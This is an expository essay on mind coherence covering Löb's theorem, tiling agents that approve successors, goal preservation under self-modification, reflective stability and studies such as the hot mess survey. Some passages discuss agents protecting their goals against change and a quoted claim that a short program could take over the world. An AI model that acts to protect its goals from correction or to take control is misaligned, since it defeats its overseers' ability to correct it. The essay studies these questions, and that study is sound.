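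To continue past the finite stages, we need a description of the later ones that a program can use, and different descriptions of the same stage can lead to very different theories. In the late 1930s, Turing proved a result about claims that every whole number passes some mechanical test, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For every true claim of this type, some description of stage ω + 1 gives a theory that proves it, as *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) recounts.

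This makes every such truth seem more accessible than it is, because the proof relies on a trick. Here is a simpler trick of the same kind. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true, and take this recipe for listing axioms: "List the usual axioms, but if an even number above 2 is ever found not to be the sum of two primes, add 1 = 2." No such number exists, so the recipe lists only the usual axioms. If we add the claim that the recipe's axioms are consistent, Goldbach's conjecture follows, because a counterexample would make them inconsistent. But we can't tell that the recipe never adds 1 = 2 unless we already know that the conjecture is true.

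Turing himself wrote that his completeness theorem was "of no value". He suggested using only carefully selected descriptions as a partial way out.

In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman obtained a stronger result by using stronger axioms. At each stage he added axioms stating that whenever the theory proves that a number has some property, the number has it. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) explains that with the right description, this procedure can prove any truth of arithmetic. But Feferman's proof also uses unusual descriptions of the axioms, and no single description that a program can follow is enough for all truths, even those of Goldbach's type. A program could list all the axioms that such a description leads to, and they would form a single theory of the kind that Gödel showed to be incomplete.

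Some infinite sequences of additions do lead to every truth of arithmetic. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying one of these sequences is harder than identifying the truths themselves, and Feferman stressed that his results therefore had limited significance for what we can know.

A mind can follow a mechanical rule part of the way. At each finite stage, it can add the claim that its current axioms are consistent, and so learn something new. It can also use judgement to choose better axioms. But if a program could reproduce that judgement, the resulting system would also be incomplete. These theorems don't establish whether any mind has judgement that no program could reproduce.

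### Tasks that never run out

Incompleteness guarantees that there will always be more truths to prove, but they might all be boring. kaarelh makes the stronger claim that mathematics will never run out of important things to discover. He calls a task infinite if, after any finite amount of progress, more remains than has been done. His other examples of infinite tasks include understanding intelligence, inventing useful technologies, physics, writing novels, cooking mushroom pies and being funny. His examples of finite tasks include finding a proof or disproof of a typical conjecture and building a particular kind of house.

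He compares progress to collecting pieces with different masses, and only finitely many can be collected in any finite time. In an infinite task, the pieces have infinite total mass, so any finite collection is a vanishing share of it. That share doesn't measure the collection's value, since a mathematical paper can be excellent even if it contains an infinitesimal part of mathematics.

An infinite task also has to remain challenging. Someone in a locked room who is rewarded daily for pressing a button always has to press it again the next day, but kaarelh doesn't want to count this as an infinite task because it offers almost nothing new.

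He argues that mathematics, thinking and technology are either all infinite or all finite. If mathematics is infinite, so is the question of how to do it, because mathematicians make progress partly by inventing new ways to think, such as the idea of a vector space. The question of how to think must then be infinite too, since it would be strange if thinking in general were infinitely easier to master than mathematical thinking. Answering that question means deciding which tools for thinking to build, and those tools are a kind of technology. Technology uses mathematics throughout, and mathematical objects are much like tools.

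*infinitude spreads*, one of the notes in his series, sets out the general rules behind these steps. One rule is that if a task is infinite, so is the question of how one should do it. Another is that if an infinite task reduces to a second task, the second is infinite too, provided the reduction is what he calls "faithful". For example, the task of mastering both mathematics and noughts and crosses, with each counting for half, includes all of mathematics, but someone can finish half of it in an afternoon, so it isn't infinite in his sense. He offers several definitions of a faithful reduction but isn't sure which is right.

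The argument starts and ends with mathematics, so it can't show that any of the three is infinite. For that, kaarelh relies on his impression that much more mathematics remains to be understood than people have understood so far, and his expectation that this will always be so. He says he's far from content with his justification. He also offers a weaker version, in which these tasks only have to be too large for anyone to come near finishing in this universe, or even just in a thousand years of human research.

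### How should we measure progress?

kaarelh admits that whether a task is infinite depends on how we measure progress. Mathematics may look finite to someone who wants to prove just one theorem. kaarelh relies on an intuitive measure, similar to the one mathematicians use when they call their subject inexhaustible, and leaves the details for later. One commenter on his notes gives the example of a game with infinitely many equally novel puzzles. The first is worth half a point, the next a quarter, then an eighth and so on. After ten puzzles, a player has 99.9% of the points she could ever get, but infinitely many puzzles remain.

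Another commenter suggests that mathematics looks finite to someone who needs it to win a conflict, but infinite to someone who wants to enjoy the future afterwards. Nell might similarly learn all the arithmetic her stall needs and then enjoy number theory for the rest of her life.

Progress can slow almost to a halt even when the task is infinite. Suppose the first discovery has a value of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. These values add up to infinity, so any finite progress is a negligible share of the total. But the first thousand discoveries are worth about 7.5 altogether, and a mind would need about 1.8 million discoveries to double that. It would keep improving forever, but its progress might eventually become too slow for us to notice.

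The measure can also change as the mind learns. kaarelh suggests that what counts as important may depend on what one already understands. If so, a mind could progress steadily by its old standards but find each year that it had only just begun by its new ones.

### Confusion and the end of thinking

kaarelh doesn't expect minds to become less confused overall, even though they become less confused about any particular finite question. As they understand more, they take an interest in more things. People also tend to work where they are still confused, because anyone who had cleared up all the confusion around a theorem would usually have finished proving it.

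The point about where people work is weak evidence about confusion in general, since a hospital's waiting room can stay full while the town gets healthier. The growth of interests is a better reason, but it depends on how many new questions each answer raises. Suppose Nell starts with ten open questions and answers all of them every year, along with any new ones raised the year before. If each answer raises two more, she has 20 open questions after one year, 40 after two and 80 after three. At the end of each year, more than half the questions she has ever asked are open. If every two answers raise only one new question on average, she'll ask about 20 questions in total and then run out.

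He pictures understanding as a blob expanding in a space with a huge number of dimensions. Any given point ends up deep inside the blob, but most of the blob is always close to its surface. The geometry is correct. In three dimensions, 27% of a ball's volume lies in the outer tenth of its radius, and in 100 dimensions more than 99.99% does. He uses the blob mainly to illustrate his view, not to argue for it.

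He thinks there are many useful ways to be confused. A vague concept, for example, can take on new meanings and connect ideas that a precise one would have kept apart. He therefore doubts that anyone could replace all confusion with probabilities for claims in a perfectly clear language. He also expects thinking to remain messy, though he grants that some parts may become more orderly because tidier thinking is easier to understand and improve.

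kaarelh also rejects the idea that history will naturally consist of a period of thinking followed by one of enjoying the results. In one version of this idea, people spend a long time working out ethics and then put their conclusions into practice. In another, minds improve themselves as far as they can and then settle into luxury. He replies that important problems won't run out, and that thinking is much of what advanced minds do and enjoy. This fits his claim that almost all values favor growth. An asteroid or self-replicating machines that consumed the planet could end all thought on Earth, but he doesn't regard such endings as the natural course of a mind's development.

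The physical limits are harder to dismiss. He accepts that thinking may have to stop when the universe runs out of usable energy, and that a burst of growth in energy use and computation could give way to a long period of slower growth, perhaps in intelligence as well. He'd like to see an economic analysis of when further thinking would no longer be worth the resources it uses. The example of the figs shows how a mind might rightly stop while important problems remained, because the next discovery wasn't worth the effort. An era of enjoyment would then follow.

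### Could one learning algorithm find everything?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that there are endlessly many mathematical concepts to learn, strategies for using them, and strategies for choosing between those strategies. But he thinks a finite, understandable learning algorithm can find them all. He says the human genome builds one into the brain, and he doubts that any mathematics is forever beyond humans except for mundane reasons, such as having too few neurons to keep everything in mind at once.

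Byrnes thinks that many settings of a learning algorithm would work well enough, and he doesn't claim that there is a single best algorithm. Suppose a learner has seen A and B followed by C 72 times, and then by something else twice. How strongly it should expect C next time depends on how regular and stable its world is, and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, far surpassed human players even though nobody had found its best settings. In his illustration, perfect settings might have let it reach the same level after 20 million games instead of 40 million, saving only 12 hours.

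kaarelh replies that we should ask how quickly a mind can solve problems, and not just whether it eventually can. A program that checks every possible string of symbols will eventually find a proof of any provable theorem, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. He also doubts that evolution, which could hardly invent a wheel, gave newborn babies anything close to an ultimate method for mathematics. People acquire many of their methods of learning after birth, including language. If they can also reprogram themselves to use whatever methods turn out to be best, he adds, it's no longer clear that the algorithm they were born with does most of the work.

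He compares Byrnes's explanation to describing the laws of physics and saying that a universe governed by them will probably produce galaxies and life. This may be true, but it explains very little about how evolution works. Something can be easy to specify but hard to understand. A cube is easy to define, for example, but it takes some thought to see that its 24 rotations match the 24 ways of rearranging its four long diagonals.

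The two disagree less than it seems about how far a fixed starting point can lead. kaarelh accepts that copying a newborn's mind and running it at 100 times human speed is a finite problem. He's even "pretty sure" that some 1,000-line program, started on a 2024 laptop with internet access, would set off a process that fairly quickly took over the world. But he denies that reading the program would let anyone understand the mind that grew from it.

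Byrnes's best evidence comes from human history. Human brains have changed little since before the invention of writing, yet people have gone from tallying sheep to algebraic geometry. kaarelh can reply that they did this by inventing numerals, algebra and textbooks, all of which changed how later generations learned. Another commenter's objection to Byrnes is that we couldn't easily notice a fundamental limit of our own. A chimpanzee wouldn't think of general relativity however much evidence it saw, and wouldn't know it was missing anything. This shows that such a limit is possible, though not that humans have one.

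Even if Byrnes is right, a mind with his algorithm could find any of infinitely many ideas but would have found only finitely many by any given date, so it would never finish. It would also still have to give up on some problems because they would take too many resources.

### What would decide between them?

kaarelh already expects that some short learning programs could produce a brilliant mathematician, so finding one wouldn't be enough to make Byrnes's case. That case would be stronger if someone could use the program to explain in advance why the mathematician would succeed and which kinds of problem would be hard for it. kaarelh thinks a system that people truly understood would either make no progress in mathematics or need more computing power than could fit in the galaxy. He is less certain about this than about his main claims. He would be wrong if an understandable system proved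 Fermat's last theorem with far less computing power and without being given the proof.

Researchers could also compare learners that start with the same algorithm but have different concepts and study methods. They could teach one group only the mathematics of 1700 and another modern mathematics, then have both learn a field that was new to them. If the modern group learned it only a little faster, most of its ability would come from the original algorithm. If it learned thousands of times faster, most would come from what people had invented since 1700, as kaarelh's view suggests.

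It would also help to know whether improvements in how to learn get smaller. If each were half the size of the last, like the yearly gains in coherence considered earlier, learning speed would have a ceiling, though the mind might still have endless things to learn.

Whether mathematics itself is infinite in kaarelh's sense is harder to test. Mathematicians could list the open questions they consider most important today, and in fifty years their successors could check how many were still open and whether newer questions mattered as much. But the successors would have to choose between today's standard of importance and their own. A field that nobody has thought of yet may seem minor by today's standard, and many of the listed questions may no longer seem important by theirs.

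## Can a mind fully endorse itself?

Nell may judge herself by new standards as she grows. At thirty she might think she runs her life well, and at sixty that she wasted half of it. Some people who expect capable minds to become unexploitable also expect them to end up approving of themselves.

A mind can approve of one part of itself without approving of the rest. Nell might be glad that she wants to run an honest stall but distrust her arithmetic after midnight. Or she might trust her reasoning but dread the person she'll be in ten years.

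### Wanting to want something

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want it. He described two addicts who both take the drug. One hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to win, so he takes the drug against his own will. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins.

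Critics asked why the second-order desire should be decisive, since it is just another desire and the addict might disapprove of it too. If a third-order desire has to resolve that, a fourth may be needed to settle whether he approves of the third, and so on. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person is wholehearted, meaning that he isn't divided about what he wants and, understanding his own state, has no active interest in changing it.

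But people can lack an interest in changing because they don't know enough. Nell may be wholehearted about paying off the thugs only because she has never heard of anyone who refused. Frankfurt's requirement that she understand her own state helps a little, but a growing mind keeps learning about itself, so its current understanding may not be enough later.

She could also become wholehearted by silencing part of herself. Say she once wanted to paint. She avoids the street with the art shop, and after some years no part of her objects to selling fruit. To her, this may feel just like having thought the matter through, even though she never weighed painting against selling fruit.

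### Proving that your proofs are right

Trust in one's own reasoning is easiest to study in a mind that accepts only what it can prove. Let *T* be a consistent system of axioms and rules with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. We might want *T* to prove, for every claim φ, that if *T* proves φ then φ is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, severely limits this:

If *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", then *T* proves φ.

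So *T* can prove that a proof of φ in *T* would be correct only if it can prove φ itself. Suppose φ is "1 = 2". A consistent *T* can't prove φ, so it can't prove that a proof of φ would be correct. *Math for AI safety* points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself: "If *T* proves *S*, then φ." Suppose *T* proved *S*. That proof can be verified in *T*, so *T* would also prove "*T* proves *S*", and from these two it would prove φ. This argument can be carried out in *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves φ". By assumption, *T* also proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". Combining these gives "if *T* proves *S*, then φ", which is *S*. So *T* proves *S* and, by the first argument, φ.

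*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) pairs this with Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of that language. A mind that thinks in this language therefore can't define truth for all its own claims, let alone prove that its methods always lead to truth.

This doesn't suggest that the proofs are wrong. A stronger system may be able to prove that everything *T* proves is true, but it can't prove this about itself.

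Too much trust can also be dangerous. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a "self-endorsement hazard". Suppose that if an automated adviser accepted the claim "the bank will fail this week", its many followers would withdraw their money and the bank would fail. If the adviser has accepted that this would happen, and its way of accepting claims obeys the same rules as proof in *T*, Löb's theorem implies that it will also accept that the bank will fail. An adviser that instead weighed evidence, or considered the effects of its announcements, needn't accept this.

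### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for a mind that wants to build a successor or rewrite itself. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in *T* that the action is safe, and it wants to hand over to a successor with the same rule. To prove that the successor's actions will be safe, it must prove in *T* that any action *T* proves safe is in fact safe. But by Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this for a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe.

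If the agent checked every action in advance, it would have to do all its successor's thinking, which would defeat the purpose of building something cleverer. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they trusted it because they understood how it searched for good moves. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about a mind whose exact actions one can't predict. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how a self-improving agent could reason this way reliably.

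Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013. They called agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. One way to get past Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker system. If *T*₁ adds to *T*₀ the assumption that *T*₀'s proofs are right, and *T*₂ does the same for *T*₁, an agent that uses *T*₂ can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀. But this sequence ends at *T*₀, and each new agent trusts less mathematics than its maker did.

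More technical methods can avoid the obstacle. But they only partly address the underlying puzzles, according to the paper's own abstract in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper. The abstract also leaves open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

Agents that trust their successors too easily have a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants somebody to press a button eventually. It trusts its successor to do so and puts the job off. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

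Yudkowsky's reason for insisting on proof is that small risks add up if a mind takes a fresh one every time it changes itself. If each change has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the mind's goals, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 changes. If the risk instead started at 0.1% and halved with each change, the total risk would stay below 0.2%, however many changes the mind made.

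A commenter asks why the proof-based model should be relevant, when one could just as easily use the Chinese economy as a model of a self-improving AI system. Yudkowsky argues that someone who couldn't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power would be too confused about chess to build a real player. This is a good reason to study the simple case first, but it doesn't show that real minds will run into the same obstacle, since people approve of their own reasoning all the time without proving that it works.

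### Chocolate and its successors

*Working through a small tiling result*, a post from May 2025, tests an idea on a toy problem. Someone either offers a program chocolate or asks whether it accepts another program as its successor. We want the program to be good, meaning that it always takes the chocolate, and so does every program in any line of successors it can start.

The obvious design is a program that accepts any successor it can prove good, but this program can't accept a copy of itself. To do so, it would have to prove that every program it can prove good really is good. If refusing chocolate makes a program bad, the accepting program would have to prove that there is no proof that a chocolate-refusing program is good. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would amount to proving its own system consistent, which a consistent system of this kind can't do.

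The post avoids this problem by redefining "good". A program counts as good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense. The program accepts only successors that it has proved good, so it automatically meets the condition on successors and can accept its copy. It shows that there will be a proof each time it accepts a successor, without having to show that all such proofs are right.

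This is clever, but we have to trust the proofs to conclude that the later programs will all take the chocolate, and the program still can't establish that the proofs deserve trust. The program also rejects some successors that seem harmless, such as one that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists. The post calls the solution brittle.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* includes a simpler program that a correspondent proposed. The program always takes the chocolate, and it accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor also always takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that the original would accept. A copy passes this test easily. But no successor can accept a program that the original would have refused, so later programs can become stricter but can't get better at recognising unfamiliar programs that are safe.

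### Trust without proof

A mind can trust itself more if it reasons with probabilities. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices that no efficient trader can exploit, and they learn to trust their later beliefs. Suppose a logical inductor gives a claim a 30% chance today. It learns that if it will put the claim above 95% next month, the claim is at least about 95% likely. It also learns not to expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. If it thinks next month's probability is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, today's should be about 40%.

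The mind sensibly makes an exception for paradoxical claims, such as "next month I'll give this claim less than a 50% chance". If the mind gives this claim exactly 50% next month, the claim is false, so the mind shouldn't adopt that probability today. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this with conditions that take effect gradually near the threshold.

These minds also come to trust the logic they learn from, as far as they need to. If the logic is consistent, they become almost certain that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction. That length can grow with the date, as fast as any computable function. But even in the long run, they never become certain that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction. Working mathematicians seem to have a similar attitude, and they still prove theorems.

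So Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a mind from having well-founded confidence in itself. But confidence in one's beliefs isn't yet approval of one's choices.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose by expected utility. They define an agent as trusting a later agent, which may be its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. Their first result concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole plan at once. They assume that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan then produces the same behaviour without the rewriting, so rewriting can never be strictly better.

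Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because a single calculation has fixed every choice and there is no later decision to trust. A more realistic agent chooses as it goes along, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask it to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of having chosen, and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. If it thinks it will press green the other time with probability *q*, it expects 10*q* dollars from green and 5(1 − *q*) from red. It therefore presses red if *q* is below a third, even though pressing green both times would earn more. This gives it a reason to become an agent that plans both choices together.

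Demski and colleagues' best theorem rules out problems like this by assumption. It also assumes that each act of self-modification changes only one of the agent's responses, and that the agent knows which rule it will use to decide. The agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know what it will do later. The researchers admit that the theorem needs another, rather strong assumption. The agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out must be at least as high as if it already knew the best option. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

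*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of working notes, relaxes that assumption. If the agent's estimate can fall short by up to $5, no self-modification can look more than $5 better than leaving itself alone. But for complete trust, that error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learned, across all the modifications it might consider, and the notes don't guarantee this.

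Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it hasn't yet seen all the consequences. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a more general difficulty in *Embedded Agency*. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its models of the world and of itself have to fit inside that world.

A mind also can't rely on a perfect test for improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats agents as programs and gives an impossibility result. It constructs adversarial candidates using a theorem by Stephen Kleene that lets programs refer to their own code. We can show the difficulty by adapting Turing's argument about the halting problem. For any judge program meant to tell whether a replacement would run the stall better than Nell, someone could write a replacement that runs the judge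 on its own code and then does the opposite of what the judge predicts. But Nell could still use a judge that approves many good replacements and rejects any it can't assess.

### Keeping your goals

Like the system that wants paperclips, most agents have a reason to protect their goals. Suppose someone offers Nell a pill that would make her care only about stacking boxes neatly. She has a reason to refuse because she now wants people to have good fruit, even though she would be delighted with her boxes after taking the pill. She might still accept if the person offering it would hand out far more good fruit in return than she could ever sell. She might also welcome a pill that cured a craving she disapproved of.

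So a mind's approval of its own goals is weak evidence that they are good. Before the first pill, Nell would refuse to give up fruit, and after it she'd refuse to give up boxes. Even if every growing mind came to endorse its goals, different minds could settle on different ones, because any goal that leads a mind to preserve it could be where that mind ends up.

Protecting a goal is also harder when a mind's concepts change. Nell has always wanted to sell fresh fruit. To her, "fresh" meant recently picked, crisp and sweet, and these qualities always went together. Then she learns that growers can keep apples in sealed rooms with very little oxygen, so that an apple picked ten months ago may be crisper than one picked last week. She can keep her goal word for word and still not know which apples count as fresh, and so which to buy.

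A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement runs into this problem when proposing an AI system whose beliefs change but whose thinking and decision rules never do. The system's main goal is built into its decision rules. The commenter notices that the goal makes sense only given certain beliefs, so a system could keep the goal unchanged and still lose track of what the goal meant.

In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an ontological crisis. He proposed translating a goal by finding the closest match between the parts of the old picture of the world and those of the new one. But the closest match depends on what we count as close. The stored apple is fresh if Nell matches by taste, but not if she matches by picking date. Her old goal doesn't determine which to use, because she never had to choose between them.

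### What do you owe your later self?

Perhaps Nell should at least keep her beliefs steady unless she learns something. Suppose she is 60% confident today that it will rain on Saturday, but tomorrow her confidence drops to 40% for no reason. Today, a customer can sell her a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Tomorrow, the customer can buy it back for 40 cents, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

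But the customer can do the same with two people. If Nell is 60% confident and Omar 40%, the customer buys a ticket from Omar for 40 cents and sells Nell one for 60. Between them they lose 20 cents whatever the weather, yet neither seems irrational just for disagreeing with the other. The philosopher David Christensen made a comparison of this kind, and Kenny Easwaran and Reuben Stern take it up in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. They deny that we have a general rational duty to cohere over time, but think there is rational pressure to agree in particular cases, sometimes with one's past or future self and sometimes with other people.

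If Nell and Omar shared a till, they'd have a good reason to agree on one price before the customer arrived. Nell normally shares a till with her future self, so she normally has the same reason to be consistent over time. But that reason depends on what the present and future Nell share, and it gets weaker the less the future Nell cares about what the present one wants.

### What survives deep change?

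So far, something in Nell has stayed the same and done the endorsing while her goals and beliefs changed. tsvibt doubts that anything we can now identify in a mind will last in this way. He expects any strong mind to learn constantly, and argues that this learning changes the mind deeply while strong pursuits of goals act on everything in it. He concludes that no part of the mind will last unless something makes it last. A feature is reflectively stable if a mind able to change itself would keep it, and tsvibt thinks most features are not.

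As Nell's stall grows into a shop and then a chain, an old shelf that nobody needs will soon be thrown out. If anything from the stall survives thirty years of rebuilding, somebody probably kept putting it back.

tsvibt applies this even to what looks like a mind's basic design. Take a mind that predicts the world by shifting probability among hypotheses. The probabilities change constantly, but the machinery that shifts them seems permanent. He replies that the agency we can write down isn't the mind's true agency. The program might rewrite itself so that the hypotheses it really entertains are no longer the ones stored under that label. In the same way, a company's decisions can all go through a board that only signs what the staff agreed over lunch.

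He accepts that some limits bind every mind, such as not being able to know what's in a cupboard without looking. But he thinks we understand such limits poorly, and that minds often do things we thought the limits ruled out. Generative AI, for example, can compress images far more than one would have expected, without breaking any law of probability.

One commenter doubts that even an extremely capable mind would think it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. This is reasonable, because rebuilding takes a lot of work and much of what a mind has built depends on its old foundations. Another says the argument isn't clear enough to analyse, especially the steps from new knowledge to deep change and from there to strong forces acting on everything. That also seems fair, since someone can learn a lot of chemistry without any pressure to change her sense of humour. A third suggests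 that people could stay in charge of how an AI system updates its goals. The goals would then last because of something outside the system, which tsvibt's argument allows.

When pressed on how far the upheaval goes, tsvibt says he has no idea what happens in the limit, but he guesses that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would become stable in some important senses. His main claim is that what we currently think of as core architecture would be overturned.

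This concession matters because a mind could then end up with stable goals even after replacing all its methods many times. For example, suppose a mind has 100 features and actively restores five of them whenever they change. Each of the others has a 10% chance of disappearing every year. After 20 years, about 12 of those 95 are left, and after 50 years probably none are. An observer would see upheaval in the early years, but eventually only the five stable features.

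But a feature can keep itself going without deserving the mind's approval. If Nell has a habit of never looking closely at her accounts, the habit itself keeps her from finding out what it costs her, so it might outlast much better ones.

### How much approval should a learning mind want?

No consistent mind that Löb's theorem covers can prove that all its own proofs are right, so it cannot fully endorse itself in that sense. A weaker sense would be for a mind to expect its later beliefs and choices to be good and to see no change to itself that it would prefer. No known theorem rules this out in general, and idealised agents achieve parts of it. But nobody has shown that a bounded mind like ours can achieve all of it while still learning and gaining new concepts.

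But such a mind would be wrong to want an endorsement that settled the question for good. Say Nell has made 400 entries in her accounts and is 99.9% confident of each. She has good reason to stand by every entry, but if her errors are independent, the chance that all 400 are right is only about 67%. Suppose a mistake would cost her $60, and a bookkeeper would find it for $5. If she skipped the check because she trusted each entry, she'd save the $5 but lose about $20 on average.

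Nell can also allow for mistakes about her goals. She might be happy to let her idea of freshness change because she has tasted the stored apples and talked to the growers, but not because somebody drugged her. She would then be endorsing a way of changing without knowing where it leads. That seems better for a learning mind to endorse than any list of its present goals, but the result may depend on the order of her experiences. If she tastes the stored apples first, she may decide that freshness is about flavour and lose interest in picking dates, whereas she may decide the opposite if she first spends a summer in an orchard.

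She'd also have to watch how she checks herself. If she asks the bookkeeper to look only at the pages she already worries about, she won't learn whether they're the right ones to worry about.

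## Are more capable people, organisations and AI systems more coherent?

Nell and most of the other minds in the arguments so far are imaginary. Researchers have also looked for coherence in real people, animals, organisations and AI models. They were mostly measuring different things, which is why their results seem to conflict.

### Spending that contradicts itself

Economists can find contradictions in what someone buys without knowing what she wants. Suppose Nell's tastes stay the same, and she has $20 a day to spend at the wholesaler's. On Monday a box of strawberries costs $2 and a box of cherries costs $1, and she buys eight boxes of strawberries and four of cherries. On Tuesday the prices are switched, and she buys four boxes of strawberries and eight of cherries.

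At Monday's prices, Tuesday's purchase would have cost $16. Nell could have bought it and spent the other $4 on more fruit, so she seems to have preferred Monday's purchase. But at Tuesday's prices, Monday's purchase would also have cost $16, so she seems to have preferred Tuesday's. No utility function that ranks more fruit above less can fit both choices.

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed measuring how much money such contradictions waste by shrinking all of a person's budgets by the same percentage until the contradictions disappear. With just under $16 a day, Nell couldn't have afforded Tuesday's purchase on Monday or Monday's on Tuesday, so her choices would no longer conflict. Since $16 is 80% of her $20 budget, she scores 0.8, where 1 is perfect consistency. Roughly, she may be wasting a fifth of her money. A wholesaler with a cold store could collect that fifth by buying on Monday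 for $16 what he sells her on Tuesday for $20, and doing the reverse when Monday's prices return.

Two purchases are an easy test to pass, because Nell would have contradicted herself only one time in nine if she had spent her $20 at random along each day's budget.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave people in the Netherlands a much harder test. According to *Who is rational?* (2011), a blog post about an early version of the study, the sample was 1,182 households. The paper's appendix explains that each participant divided tokens between a red account and a blue one in 25 rounds. In each round, a computer chose a budget line at random, which set how many tokens in one account the participant had to give up for a token in the other. The 25 rounds give 300 pairs of choices that might conflict, so careless choices are much more likely to show up.

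People's consistency varied a lot within and between social groups. A consistency score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) went with 15–19% more household wealth. In their 2011 version, Choi and colleagues took account of income, education and family structure, and the link hardly changed when they added past income, risk tolerance and personality test results. They also found that people with higher incomes, people with more education, men and the young were more consistent.

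This fits the idea that inconsistency costs people money, but it doesn't establish it. A general habit of taking care could help someone both to divide tokens consistently and to save. The finding that younger people were more consistent is also some evidence against the idea that people remove their flaws over time, since older people have had longer to do it. But Choi and colleagues compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they aged, and the young may just have found it easier to pick points on a graph.

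The test measures whether a person's choices fit a single scale, which is one part of counting-down coherence, but not whether that scale is sensible. Someone who put every token in the red account would get a perfect score, even if both accounts were equally likely to pay out and red tokens cost three times as much as blue ones.

### Raisins in a tube

Biologists have run similar tests on animals. In 2001 Thomas Waite reported an experiment with gray jays, which could collect raisins by going into a tube. The birds preferred one raisin near the entrance to two raisins further in, and two raisins to three that were further in still. If their preferences were transitive, they would also have preferred the one raisin to the three, but they didn't.

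A jay could end up with circular preferences by comparing the two tubes in front of it rather than giving each tube a score. It might ignore one extra raisin when the other tube is safer, but not two. This rule could work well enough in the woods, where nobody arranges the jay's options to produce a circle. The experiment shows that an animal can survive without transitive preferences. It can't show whether cleverer animals have fewer circular preferences, because Waite tested only one species.

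### Does getting smarter make you a hotter mess?

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He tested it by asking for the opinions of people he knew, all of whom had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

Four people together listed 60 entities, which were machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One person both listed entities and ranked them by intelligence, so there were 14 participants. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants his theory, and he shuffled the entities before each person ranked them.

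He told the first group to judge how capable an entity was and to ignore how well it used its capabilities. He put three questions to the second group, which he meant as different ways of asking the same thing:

- how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimise "a single fixed utility function";
- how well its behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals;
- how far it was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

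Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. At similar levels of intelligence, the machine learning models ranked far lower for coherence than living creatures.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed strongly about coherence. This may be because the three questions aren't equivalent. A commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* points out that the first two bring to mind an agent that wants one well-defined thing, so a thermostat looks more coherent than Google. The third is about parts that work against each other. An organisation that pursued hundreds of unrelated goals without undermining any of them would do badly on the first question and well on the third.

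Sohl-Dickstein calls his survey a pilot and suggests another way it could mislead. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things that we don't understand. If so, the raters measured how hard an entity's behaviour is for humans to understand. This is the reverse of the Arbital argument that a mind much cleverer than the observer should look flawless. But an observer may find no particular mistake in such a mind and still be unable to tell what it's trying to do.

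He also allows that the trend could reverse. Sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as people may do when they found an organisation with a mission. The first view of growth predicts this, and a survey of only present-day people, companies and machines can't rule it out.

Critics have mostly disputed his inference about danger from AI. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub thinks it more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings than how coherent it is. This is a fair objection to the inference, but it doesn't affect the rankings.

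### Two ways to get things wrong

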